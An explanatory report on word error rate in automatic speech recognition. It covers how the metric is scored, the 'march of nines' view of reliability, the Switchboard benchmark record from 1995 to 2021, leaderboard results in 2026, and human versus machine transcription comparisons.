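# Word error rates in speech recognition and what they show about reliability

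## Word error rate and nines of accuracy

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns speech into text. It produces captions, dictated messages, meeting notes and the commands that voice assistants act on. Researchers have measured its accuracy in much the same way since the late 1980s. They run a system on a fixed set of recordings, called a benchmark, compare the output with a human transcript, and publish the share of words the system got wrong. Few AI abilities have been measured for so long. On recorded American telephone calls, the error rate fell from over 40% in the mid-1990s to about 6% in 2016, and the best systems of 2026 have error rates below 2% on some benchmarks.

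A falling benchmark error rate does not directly show whether people can depend on a speech recognition system, or how soon they will be able to. The published figure is an average over words, while people depend on whole sentences. Judging reliability therefore takes evidence and some short arithmetic, which is easy to get wrong because of this difference.

### Scoring a transcript

The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). Scorers start from a reference transcript, the human-made text that they treat as correct, and find the smallest number of single-word edits that would turn it into the system's output. An edit can replace a word (a substitution, S), leave one out (a deletion, D) or add one (an insertion, I). With N words in the reference transcript,

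WER = (S + D + I) / N

NIST's *ASR Metrics* gives the same formula; NIST, the US standards agency, ran many of the field's evaluations. Suppose someone dictates "call the clinic and ask for doctor reed on monday", and the system gets most of it:

| Reference | call | the | clinic | and | ask | for | – | doctor | reed | on | monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | call | – | clinic | and | ask | for | the | doctor | read | on | monday |
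| Error | | D | | | | | I | | S | | |

Three errors against ten reference words make a WER of 30%.

Only one alignment of these two sentences needs just three edits, but ties for the fewest edits are common. *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) gives an invented example in which the reference is "some things are worth noting" and the output is "something worth nothing period". Eleven alignments reach the minimum of five edits, and one of them marks "worth" as an error although the word is in both texts. The split into substitutions, deletions and insertions depends on which alignment the software picks, but the total does not, so the split is less reliable than the WER.

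WER can exceed 100% because inserted words add to the errors without adding to N. If a speaker says "yes" and the output is "yes i guess so", the WER is 300%. Every reference word is either correct, substituted or deleted, so WER exceeds 100% exactly when inserted words outnumber correct ones. *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) gives results for a system with no training on that variety of Kurdish, and the WER was 101% for one of the five speakers and 102% for another. For all five together the WER was 98%, yet the error counts imply that the system got 1,419 of 9,763 words right. It also inserted 1,209 words, which nearly cancelled out the correct ones in the WER calculation. "Accuracy" defined as 100% minus WER is therefore a slightly stricter measure than the share of words a system recognised.

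Before comparing the two texts, scorers normalize them. They usually strip capitals and punctuation, and they decide whether "colour" matches "color", whether "seven" matches "7", and whether a missing "um" is a mistake. These decisions all change the score, even though they don't concern how well the system recognized the speech. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, streamed 106 dictated English messages, all read by one person, to eleven current systems and at first left numbers as each system wrote them. Mismatches between digits and number words made up 16% of one OpenAI system's errors, even though it had recognized the numbers correctly. When the researchers rescored the messages from a quiet room with a common normalizer that writes numbers as digits and drops fillers, every system's WER fell by 1.0 to 3.8 percentage points, and the ranking hardly changed.

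The choice of reference transcript mattered about as much. The reader in that study had strayed from the script in about 4% of words, often by repeating or correcting something. Google's Gemini transcriber had a WER of 6.9% against the script and 3.7% against a record of what the reader actually said. With a setting that deletes repeats and false starts, its WER was 3.9% against the script and 4.6% against the spoken record. Someone dictating an email wants the intended text, while a court reporter wants the words as spoken, so the better setting may differ between them. A scoring choice that changes WER by one point matters little when WER is 40%, but equals half the remaining error when WER is 2%.

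The formula also gives every word the same weight. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) gives the example of the name Patrick. Writing "Patricia" instead counts the same as writing "playing", though a reader could probably recover from the first error. In the clinic sentence, the two stray instances of "the" account for two thirds of the WER, but only the misspelt name is likely to cause trouble. Errors in names have little effect on the average because names are rare. They made up 183 of the 10,776 words in the dictation test by Mansoor and colleagues, where Deepgram's system wrote 81% of names correctly, compared with 91% of other words. That gap added about 0.2 points to its WER. Some tests score names and other critical words separately for this reason.

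### Counting in nines

Engineers often describe reliability in nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three. For speech recognition the count is

nines = −log10(WER)

with WER as a fraction, so that each tenfold cut in error adds one. The scale allows values in between. A WER of 40% is 0.4 nines, 5% is 1.3, and 2% is 1.7. On this scale the celebrated fall on telephone calls, from 40% to 6%, covers about 0.8 of a nine.

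Nines of accuracy use a logarithm so that they track relative error reduction, the share of existing errors that an improvement removes. Cutting the word error rate from 10% to 5% and cutting it from 2% to 1% both remove half the errors, so each adds 0.3 nines and halves the work of someone correcting the transcripts. The absolute reduction is five percentage points in the first case and one in the second, which makes the second improvement look a fifth as large.

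The pace of progress then has a natural unit. If WER falls from W₀ to W₁ over some number of years,

years per nine = years elapsed / log10(W₀ / W₁)

A field that takes five years to go from 20% to 10% is moving at 5 / 0.30, or about 17 years per nine. If the time per nine stays constant at T years, the error rate follows an exponential decline, WER(t) = W₀ × 10^(−t/T). Here is an imaginary field that starts at 40% and gains a nine every ten years:

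| Year | WER | Nines | Points removed in the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.4 | – |
| 10 | 4% | 1.4 | 36 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 0.04% | 3.4 | 0.36 |

About 21% of the remaining errors disappear every year over the whole period, which gives a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic error axis. On an ordinary chart, the same decline looks like a steep drop in the first decade followed by twenty years of diminishing returns, so a flat-looking tail there is not evidence of a slowdown. Progress would have slowed if the second decade had ended at, say, 2% instead of 0.4%. That would be a gain of 0.3 nines in ten years, or one nine every 33 years.

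### From words to whole sentences

A person dictating a message cares whether the whole message is transcribed correctly, which depends on its length as much as on the word error rate (WER). If each word has the same chance of being wrong, equal to the WER, and errors are independent, then the chance that all n words are correct is (1 − WER)^n.

| WER | 20-word sentence perfect | 200-word message perfect |
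|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | almost never |
| 5% | 36% | almost never |
| 1% | 82% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% |

At 5% WER, nearly two in three 20-word sentences would contain a mistake. Once errors are rare, the chance that a sentence contains one is close to the WER times the number of words. Accuracy for 20-word sentences is therefore about 1.3 nines lower than accuracy for single words, since log10(20) is about 1.3. For a 200-word message, it is about 2.3 nines lower. An extra nine of word accuracy eventually adds a nine of message accuracy, but message accuracy starts much lower.

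Speech recognition errors are not statistically independent. Gillick and Cox (1989), in *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*, warned that a significance test which assumes independent errors suits isolated words better than connected speech. Duta, Schwartz and Makhoul (2006), in *Analysis of the errors produced by the 2004 BBN speech recognition system*, found that many of the remaining errors in broadcast news and telephone speech came in clusters, as did the correct words.

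Results that include both the WER and the share of utterances with no error show the size of the effect. *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026) reports both for two versions of OpenAI's open Whisper model, on 100 utterances each. The result pages for two models built with ESPnet, an open-source speech toolkit, also report both. One page covers LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings with an easier "clean" test and a harder "other" test, and the other covers sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*. The fourth column below gives the share of error-free utterances that the WER and average length would predict if word errors were independent.

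| Recordings | WER | Words per utterance | Perfect if independent | Perfect in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pashto, larger model | 24.4% | 7.8 | 11% | 34% |
| Pashto, smaller model | 20.3% | 8.7 | 14% | 53% |
| LibriSpeech "other" | 19.5% | 17.8 | 2% | 16% |
| LibriSpeech "clean" | 6.9% | 20.1 | 24% | 42% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 1.5% | 16.9 | 77% | 80% |

The two Pashto models were tested on different data, so their rows do not show which is better. Every row has more perfect utterances than independence predicts, and the harder material has several times more. Part of the gap arises because utterances vary in length, and short ones are error-free more often than the average length would suggest. But that can hardly explain the difference between a predicted 14% and an observed 53%. At 1.5% WER on carefully read news, the gap nearly closes, so the simple formula may be a fair guide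 for easy speech, though this result comes from one small test of 333 sentences.

At a given WER, clustering makes the typical sentence more accurate but concentrates the errors in the remaining sentences. For example, with a WER of 5% on 20-word sentences and no insertions, no sentence is perfect if each contains exactly one wrong word, but 95% are perfect if one sentence in twenty is completely wrong and the rest have no errors.

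Mansoor and colleagues make the same point with a dictation of eleven sentences, where a WER of 9% may come from small slips spread evenly through the text or from the loss of one sentence while the other ten are perfect. Their recordings include something close to the second case. When the reader whispered, four of the eleven systems had a WER of 50% or more on five or six of the 16 messages, while the other seven had none that high. Two of those four systems, from AssemblyAI and Zoom, had similar whispered WERs of 30.5% and 34.7%. But AssemblyAI's cut off the last three or more words of four messages and Zoom's did this to none, although with only 16 messages that difference could be chance. A missing ending is harder to spot than a garbled word because it leaves no visible gap, so the user may send the message without noticing.

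The table of perfect sentences is therefore a baseline, and it is pessimistic for most speech. A single WER is an average, so finding out how often a system fails badly requires looking at how errors vary across sentences, speakers and conditions.

### The claim that every nine costs the same

Andrej Karpathy led self-driving development at Tesla for five years. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he explained that driverless cars had taken so long because the work was a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, he said, and "every single nine is the same amount of work." He loosely estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in those five years.

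Alyssa Vance, who had worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, had published a milder version three years earlier. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) says that each additional nine is "typically another unit of engineering effort". Vance's second argument is more relevant to dependability. Vance argued that benchmarks measure a model's average performance, while driving and many other jobs require it to match human performance in the worst case. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, which at 100 decisions per mile is one fatal error in ten billion decisions. One commenter objected that most of those decisions are not a matter of life and death, since a driver can correct a bad one with the next. The objection also applies to dictation, since a person can reread a message and repair it, but not to a voice command that has already gone through.

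Vance also noted that a benchmark cannot measure very high reliability. The standard test of handwritten digits has 10,000 images, a few of which are ambiguous, and the best models level off around 99.9% accuracy. Speech benchmarks have the same limit. LibriSpeech's clean test has 52,576 words, so a system with four nines of accuracy would make about five errors on it, and mistakes in the reference transcript would far outnumber them.

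Neither Karpathy nor Vance offers data for the rule that each nine takes the same amount of work. *The March of Nines*, an essay on Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, describes that rule as workplace folklore and adds that some technologists think each nine takes ten times the effort of the one before. If a nine took five years and yearly effort stayed constant, the next would take another five years under the equal-work rule and fifty under the tenfold rule.

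Both rules are about effort, but a benchmark series shows only when error rates fell, so testing the rules requires an estimate of how much work the field did each year. Suppose that a nine was added every ten years while yearly effort doubled every five. The pace would be steady, but each nine would have taken four times as much work as the one before it. If effort includes computing power and training data, it is hard to believe that speech recognition's yearly effort stayed level from the 1990s to the 2020s, so a steady pace would count against the equal-work rule. Without an estimate of effort, the dates can test only the calendar version of the claim, that each tenfold cut in error takes as long as the last.

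## Benchmark error rates from 1988 to 2026

The longest record for conversational speech comes from Switchboard, a collection of recorded US telephone calls between strangers. The best reported WER on Switchboard-type calls fell from 43% in 1995 to 4.3% in 2021, a tenfold drop, or one nine, in 26 years. Progress was very uneven. Depending on which two results one compares, the pace works out to anything from 10 to more than 50 years per nine, partly because the test recordings changed. On the tests researchers use in 2026, error rates seem to be falling faster than they did on Switchboard overall, though much of that speech is easier to recognize than a phone call.

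### The government evaluations

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded most of the early test sets, and NIST ran the evaluations. Several laboratories transcribed the same recordings, and NIST scored all the transcripts in the same way. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, a slide that reproduces a NIST chart from 1999, begins in 1988 with tasks such as Resource Management, which had a vocabulary of about a thousand words. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) explains that Resource Management also had a tightly controlled grammar, and that DARPA then moved on to sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*, to broadcast news and eventually to telephone conversation. Each task was harder for machines than the one before.

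According to *Learning string edit distance*, the same technology in summer 1996 had a WER above 45% on the telephone conversations in Switchboard and below 5% on read speech. That gap is about one nine, as much as the field gained on Switchboard over the next 25 years. People on the telephone hesitate, restart their sentences and correct themselves, which people reading a newspaper aloud mostly don't do. A chart that followed only the newest benchmark would therefore show error rates rising sharply in the 1990s.

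Recognition of broadcast news improved quickly while NIST was testing it. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998), in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, reported a lowest WER of 13.5%, down from 16.2% the year before. At that rate, adding a nine of reliability, or cutting errors tenfold, would take about 13 years. Computing power was a constraint at the time, and the evaluation had a separate category for systems that processed a recording in less than ten times its length. The best of these had a WER of 16.1%, almost the same as the best unrestricted system of the previous year.

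Error rates on telephone calls were still very high. In the first full Switchboard evaluation, in April 1995, the best error rate was 43% with adaptation to each speaker's voice and 50% without it, according to ISIP, a speech research group at Mississippi State University. In autumn 1997, six sites transcribed calls from Switchboard-II, a newer collection, and from CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and family. Their error rates ranged from 35% to 43% on Switchboard-II and from 54% to 58% on CallHome.

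In March 2000, NIST tested speech recognition systems on a set of Switchboard and CallHome recordings, and the Switchboard part later became the field's best-known benchmark. Cambridge University's system had a word error rate of 25.4% on the full set (NIST, 2000). *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives Cambridge's error rate on the Switchboard part as 19.3%, which implies about 31% on CallHome.

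NIST also scored a system that the company Dragon had built for the 1998 evaluation, and its WER was 30.0%. Old and new systems are seldom tested on the same recordings, so this comparison is more informative than most. New systems from AT&T, BBN and SRI scored between 29.0% and 30.2%, hardly better than Dragon's. Cambridge's new system made 15% fewer errors than Dragon's. If Dragon's system was typical of the best in 1998, errors were falling at a pace that would take about 28 years to cut them tenfold, or add one nine of reliability.

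Dragon's score also suggests that the recordings had become easier. In autumn 1997 Dragon had a WER of 48.9% over both kinds of call. One year of engineering is unlikely to explain a drop from there to 30.0%, a figure most sites had still not improved on by 2000. Easier recordings may also explain some of the fall in the best Switchboard figure, from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000.

Progress on telephone speech then slowed. NIST's later tests included telephone conversations until autumn 2004 and covered only meetings from 2005, according to its *Rich Transcription Evaluation*. IBM won the 2004 telephone evaluation with a WER of 15.2%. Saon and colleagues wrote that, about a decade later, many laboratories could easily reach 12% to 14% on the 2000 Switchboard recordings with much simpler systems.

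Even that small gain may not be real, because the 2004 recordings were probably harder. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that one IBM model scored 7.2% on the 2000 Switchboard recordings and 10.1% on those from 2004. If the same ratio held for IBM's 2004 system, it would have scored about 11% on the 2000 recordings, better than most systems published ten years later. This estimate is rough, because later models may have been unusually good at the 2000 recordings, which everyone had used as a test set for years.

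### The Switchboard record after 2010

Error rates began to fall again with deep neural networks. IBM's 2015 system had a WER of 8.0% on Switchboard, making 23% fewer errors than IBM's previous best. Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reached 5.8% in 2016 and called it human parity because the professional transcribers they tested had scored 5.9%. IBM reported 5.5% in early 2017, and Microsoft announced 5.1% a few months later.

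In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) reported a word error rate of 4.3% and described this as "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark". It was still the best published result a year later, according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022).

| Year | System | Switchboard | CallHome | Recordings |
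|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Best in evaluation | 43% | – | 1995 evaluation |
| 1997 | Best in evaluation | 35.1% | 53.7% | 1997 evaluation (Switchboard-II) |
| 2000 | Cambridge | 19.3% | about 31% | 2000 test set |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% | – | 2004 evaluation |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 14.1% | 2000 test set |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 11.0% | 2000 test set |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 10.3% | 2000 test set |
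| 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | – | 2000 test set |
| 2021 | IBM | 4.3% | 6.8% | 2000 test set |

Only the rows for the 2000 test set use the same recordings. The Switchboard part of that set has only 2.1 hours of speech from 40 people, or about 21,400 words. A system with a 4.3% error rate makes about 920 errors on it, and the improvement from 5.1% to 4.3% is about 170 fewer errors.

### What lowered the error rate

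For most of this history, recognizers worked by combining two statistical models. Given a recording A, the system searched for the word sequence W that maximized

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability of those sounds given those words. The second, the language model, is the probability that anyone would say those words. Until about 2011, the usual acoustic model was a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states. Each state corresponds roughly to a piece of a speech sound and has a probability distribution over the sounds it can produce. The usual language model counted short runs of words in a large body of text. Researchers spent the 1990s and 2000s refining both, for instance by adjusting the models to each speaker.

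From about 2011, laboratories replaced the sound distributions in the acoustic model with deep neural networks. Saon and colleagues credit these networks with letting small teams match results that had taken IBM an elaborate system in 2004. Neural language models followed. By 2021, researchers could also train a single "end-to-end" network to turn sound directly into text. One such network had an error rate of 4.7% on Switchboard without a separate language model, and Tüske and colleagues needed four networks and two extra language models to reduce that to 4.3%.

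In 2015 Saon and colleagues extrapolated from past trends and predicted that within a decade speech recognition would match human accuracy on Switchboard, which they took to be an error rate of about 4%. They thought this would probably require several orders of magnitude more training data. The date was a good guess, but the extra data proved unnecessary for this test. IBM reached 4.3% in six years with about 2,000 hours of transcribed speech, roughly what it had used in 2015.

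Two experiments suggest how much more training data alone would have reduced errors. At Microsoft, Xiong and colleagues trained the same type of network on 300 hours of speech and on 2,000 hours, and its Switchboard WER fell from 7.7% to 6.6%. At IBM, Tüske and colleagues went from 5.0% to 4.3% with the same increase in data, though they also enlarged their models. In both cases, nearly seven times as much speech reduced errors by 14%. If every further sevenfold increase did the same, adding one nine of reliability, a tenfold reduction in errors, would take about 15 such increases, which is far more speech than anybody has recorded. Errors on CallHome fell more, by 26% at Microsoft and 32% at IBM, perhaps because a small training set leaves more to learn about casual speech.

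The 2016 Microsoft system shows where the rest of the progress came from. This table follows one of its networks, a ResNet, which is a design that researchers had first used on images:

| Step | Switchboard WER | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 11.1% | – |
| Add a numerical summary of the speaker's voice | 10.0% | 10% |
| Train it to favour the right words over competing ones | 8.6% | 14% |
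| Re-rank candidate transcripts with neural language models | 6.6% | 23% |
| Combine its output with that of other networks | 5.8% | 12% |

Each percentage reduction applies to the errors left by the previous step, so together these steps removed 48% of the errors, or 0.28 of a nine. The ResNet did better than average in the early steps. Across its networks, Microsoft reported typical error reductions of 5% to 8% from the voice summary and 7% to 10% from the new training method. Another technique, which trained neighbouring units in a network to behave more alike, removed 5% to 10% of errors.

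Even the 23% gain from language models combined several smaller gains. The first neural language model cut the WER from 8.6% to 7.6%. The team then added text from the web, a second layer, models that processed the sentence backwards and a different type of network. The second layer did not change the WER, and none of the other additions lowered it by more than 0.4 percentage points.

If each improvement removes a share r of the remaining errors, the number of improvements needed for one nine is

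n = log(0.1) / log(1 − r)

Adding a nine of reliability means cutting the error rate tenfold, which takes about 32 improvements if each one cuts the remaining errors by 7%. It would take 45 at 5% and 22 at 10%. Gains in the 1990s could be much smaller. ISIP describes a 1996 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University where one team cut its baseline error by 9%, but three others managed about 2% each. At 2%, adding a nine takes 114 improvements.

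A technique often removes a smaller share of errors when engineers add it to a system that already has the others, and these counts don't allow for that. In IBM's 2015 work, a new type of network unit removed 8% of the errors from a basic network but only 3% once IBM combined that network with a second one. Tüske and colleagues found that a better training algorithm removed 7% of errors by itself and 4% when the system also used a separate language model. Two techniques may fix the same mistakes, so 32 published improvements of 7% will probably add up to less than a nine.

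Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work would hold if each improvement took similar effort and removed a similar share of the remaining errors, whatever the starting point. Later improvements may remove a smaller share because techniques overlap. But a new kind of model can make many older techniques unnecessary, as deep networks did around 2011 and end-to-end networks did later.

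### Years per nine on Switchboard

The calendar version of the claim, that each additional nine of reliability takes about the same number of years, is easy to test with dated results, because that number should be similar in every span of the record.

| Span | WER | Nines gained | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2021 | 43% to 4.3% | 1.00 | 26 |
| 1995–2016 | 43% to 5.8% | 0.87 | 24 |
| 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 0.35 | 14 |
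| 2000–2015 | 19.3% to 8.0% | 0.38 | 39 |
| 2015–2017 | 8.0% to 5.1% | 0.20 | 10 |
| 2017–2021 | 5.1% to 4.3% | 0.07 | 54 |

The estimated rate of improvement depends on the period measured. Correct figures could have supported an estimate of ten years per nine (a tenfold reduction in errors) in 2017 and 54 years per nine in 2021. The two long spans give similar estimates mainly because they share most of their years. The whole record covers only one nine, so it cannot show whether the second takes as long as the first.

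Estimates from short spans are also unreliable. Because the error rates are rounded, the 2017–2021 figure of 54 years could be anywhere from 48 to 62. The figure also rises with each year that passes without a new record, so extending the span to 2022, when 4.3% was still the best published result, raises it to 67 years. The fast pace of 2015 to 2017 is biased in the opposite direction, because that span starts when neural methods had just begun to lower error rates and ends on a new record.

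At least part of the slowdown on Switchboard after 2017 comes from the test itself. Between IBM's 2017 and 2021 systems, the Switchboard WER fell from 5.5% to 4.3%, a pace of 37 years per nine (a tenfold reduction in errors). On CallHome, a harder test, the WER of the same two systems fell from 10.3% to 6.8%, or 22 years per nine, which is slightly faster than the long-run Switchboard average. As the Switchboard WER falls, errors in the reference transcripts and ambiguous words make up more of what remains.

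Researchers had also been tuning their systems on the 2000 test set for years, and Tüske and colleagues chose some of their settings on it directly. This tuning could have exaggerated the falls in error rates. IBM checked for this in 2017 using four older test sets that it said nobody had used for more than a decade. A series of changes to one acoustic model cut errors by 10% on Switchboard and by 8% to 12% on the older sets. Error rates were higher on the older sets, at 9.6% to 10.7%, compared with 7.2% on Switchboard. In that round of work, Switchboard therefore overstated accuracy but gave about the right rate of improvement, which is the measure needed to count nines.

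### Scores in 2026

Researchers now rarely rely on one set of phone calls. The Open ASR Leaderboard, hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, averages results over several public collections. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the standings as of 27 March 2026, when the leaderboard compared 86 models. The main English ranking uses clips of up to about 30 seconds from audiobooks, meetings, earnings calls, TED talks, podcasts and the European Parliament. Cohere's model led with an average WER of 5.42%, and the tenth-place model was only 0.63 percentage points behind. The best average on longer English recordings was 7.32%.

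Most of the leading models begin with a Conformer, a network that processes both local patterns in the sound and more distant context. A decoder then produces the text. In six of the top ten models, the decoder is a large language model that was trained on huge amounts of written text before it was trained on speech. Neural language models produced the largest single gain in Microsoft's 2016 system, and developers are still finding gains from better language modeling. However, simpler decoders are several times faster.

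Training on large collections of multilingual speech has expanded language coverage more than it has lowered the best English error rates. OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 handles 99 languages and averages a WER of 7.44% on the English test, well behind the leaders. When NVIDIA extended its Parakeet model from English to 25 languages, its English WER rose from 6.05% to 6.32%. A similar extension of NVIDIA's Canary model raised its English WER by 0.65 points.

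The lowest overall scores come from another index, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* describes about eight hours of English audio in three parts:

| Part | Recordings | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | 469 clips of requests and other prompts | 250 minutes | 50% |
| VoxPopuli | 628 clips from the European Parliament | 119 minutes | 25% |
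| Earnings22 | 6 corporate earnings calls | 115 minutes | 25% |

AA-AgentTalk is a held-out test, so developers could not have trained or tuned on its recordings. The speakers have 17 groups of accents and use their own devices, but they all read scripted prompts aloud, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026). About 70% of the recordings come from quiet rooms, and in 75% the speaker uses a natural voice. When the firm launched this version of the index in February 2026, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had the lowest word error rate, at 2.3% overall, with 1.6% on the prompts, 1.8% on the parliamentary clips and 4.1% on the earnings calls.

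The same model averaged 5.83% on the Open ASR Leaderboard a month later. The two tests use different recordings. Artificial Analysis had also corrected the reference transcripts for its two public sets and dropped a collection of meetings whose transcripts it considered too unreliable to fix. The gap between the two scores is 0.4 of a nine, more than the gain on Switchboard from 2015 to 2021. A headline that compares the lower score with an older figure from another test can make a difference between the tests look like years of progress.

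The most striking jump so far came that September. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reports Artificial Analysis' announcement that the Chinese company StepFun had cut its error rate from 4.7% to 1.7% in one release, which would be a gain of 0.44 of a nine. By late November, however, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed StepAudio 3 at 2.5%, with no explanation beside the score. By that figure, the release gained 0.27 of a nine, still as much as Switchboard records gained between 2015 and 2021. Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview now had the best score, 1.7%, followed by ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 at 1.9%.

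StepFun was catching up, which is easier than setting a record. The November leaderboard has scores for several pairs of older and newer models on the same recordings:

| Company | Older model | Newer model | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun (StepAudio) | 4.7% | 2.5% | 47% |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o Transcribe, GPT Transcribe) | 4.0% | 3.3% | 18% |
| Mistral (Voxtral Mini Transcribe) | 3.6% | 2.2% | 39% |
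| Zoom (Scribe Pro) | 2.8% | 2.1% | 25% |
| Microsoft (MAI-Transcribe) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 17% |
| ElevenLabs (Scribe) | 2.2% | 1.9% | 14% |

Apart from OpenAI, the companies that started with higher error rates reduced them by a larger percentage. ElevenLabs already had one of the lower error rates, and its new version reduced it by 14%, equivalent to about two of the 7% improvements that were once enough for a research paper. This reduction is a better guide than StepFun's larger one to how fast the best systems are improving.

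The best score on the index fell from 2.3% in February to 1.7% in November. Some of this drop reflects easier scoring. The firm changed its rules twice in the spring to accept more ways of writing the same thing, and Scribe v2, which scored 2.3% in February, now stands at 2.2%. Measured from 2.2%, the drop to 1.7% took nine months. At that pace, adding a nine of reliability (cutting errors tenfold) would take about seven years, though rounding in the scores allows anything from six to nine.

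The index for live transcription gives an even more extreme result. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed ElevenLabs' live model at a 3.6% word error rate in June, when it was among the leaders on price and accuracy together. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot* (2026) reports that Microsoft had taken first place with 2.5% by 1 October. At that rate, errors would fall tenfold every two years, adding a nine of reliability each time. The drop is large, but four months of data are too few to support that projection.

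A longer comparison is more useful. OpenAI released Whisper Large v2 in December 2022, and its hosted version scores 4.1% on the current Artificial Analysis index. The fall from 4.1% to 1.7% by November 2026 implies roughly ten years per nine, or tenfold reduction in errors. On the Open ASR Leaderboard, comparing Whisper Large v3, from November 2023, with the leader in March 2026 gives about 17 years per nine. Progress would be slower on both estimates if another system was better than Whisper at the time. Scores also depend on setup, and Whisper Large v3 ranges from 4.1% to 10.1% on the Artificial Analysis index depending on which company hosts it.

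These rates are evidence against a slowdown. Both are faster than the 26 years that Switchboard took, even though error rates are now lower, and progress shows no sign of leveling off on a logarithmic scale. But this evidence covers only the kinds of speech in the tests. Half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of read prompts, and the other half comes from public recordings, where some of the gain could come from optimizing for the test set. Neither half contains casual conversation between friends. The best dated series here for that kind of speech is still CallHome, which was improving at about 22 years per nine when its error rate reached 6.8% in 2021.

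The 43% error rate in 1995 was measured on telephone conversations, while the 1.7% rate in 2026 was measured largely on scripted prompts and speeches, so the two don't form a single trend. The fall between them is 1.4 nines in 31 years, or 22 years per nine, which is close to the earlier long-run pace only by coincidence. The error rate on read speech was already below 5% in 1996, and starting from that figure would give a much slower pace.

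The field keeps changing tests in this way because once the best systems are within a few tenths of a point of each other, a benchmark no longer helps people choose between them or find what still goes wrong. On 2 December 2026 the Open ASR Leaderboard added a collection of workplace recordings full of file paths, commands and phone numbers. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports that Whisper Large v3 and the multilingual Parakeet model both have error rates near 10% on it, compared with 7.4% and 6.3% respectively on the leaderboard's earlier average.

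## Comparisons of human and machine transcribers

A WER of 5% is hard to judge without knowing how well people do on the same recordings. Conversation has many mumbled, clipped and overlapping words, and two careful listeners will write some of them down differently. Researchers therefore give the recordings to human transcribers, score their transcripts the same way as the software's, and call it human parity when the machine's error rate is no higher. Microsoft reported parity on Switchboard in October 2016, and IBM disputed the claim five months later. Between the two reports, the measured human error rate changed more than the machine error rate, because it depends heavily on how the transcribers work.

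### Lippmann's comparison of 1997

Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, collected published results on six sets of recordings, from spoken digits to telephone calls. For each set Lippmann, who worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, took the lowest human error rate and the lowest machine error rate. Here are the results for five of them, with two microphones for the business news:

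| Speech | People | Best machine | Machine errors per human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (share of strings wrong) | 0.009% | 0.72% | 80 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 1.6% | 5% | 3 |
| Resource Management sentences | 0.1% | 3.6% | over 30 |
| Business news, good microphone | 0.4% | 6.6% | 16 |
| Business news, cheap microphone | 0.8% | 24% | 30 |
| Switchboard calls | 4% | 43% | 11 |

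In the sixth comparison, listeners heard short clips from Switchboard and decided whether each contained a particular keyword. When the clips included two extra seconds of speech on either side, they made 8 mistakes in 2,314 decisions. The best software missed 31% of the keywords, though it had the harder task of searching whole conversations.

People were ahead by at least one nine on every row except the letters, where their recordings were harder because the letters were run together instead of spoken one at a time. Poor sound widened the gap. The cheap microphone doubled the human error rate and nearly quadrupled the machine's. Spontaneous speech was also a problem. In one experiment, people held a conversation and later read a transcript of it aloud, and a machine's WER was 52.6% for the conversation and 28.8% for the reading.

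Lippmann warned that both columns overstate performance. Developers had tuned a different machine for each test, so no single machine achieved all the machine scores. Many of the human listeners could replay the recordings, and experimenters corrected their spelling of names and sometimes counted the majority vote of three listeners as one answer. On the business news, individual listeners averaged 1.9% across the microphones and committees of three averaged 0.5%, so using committees alone reduced the human error rate by almost three quarters.

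Human error rates also depended on who was listening. In another study that Lippmann cites, native English speakers had a WER of 2.6% on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and Dutch listeners had 7.4%. One American system had a WER of 5.2% on the half of those sentences that Americans had read aloud. A machine may therefore have matched some non-native listeners on read speech by 1995.

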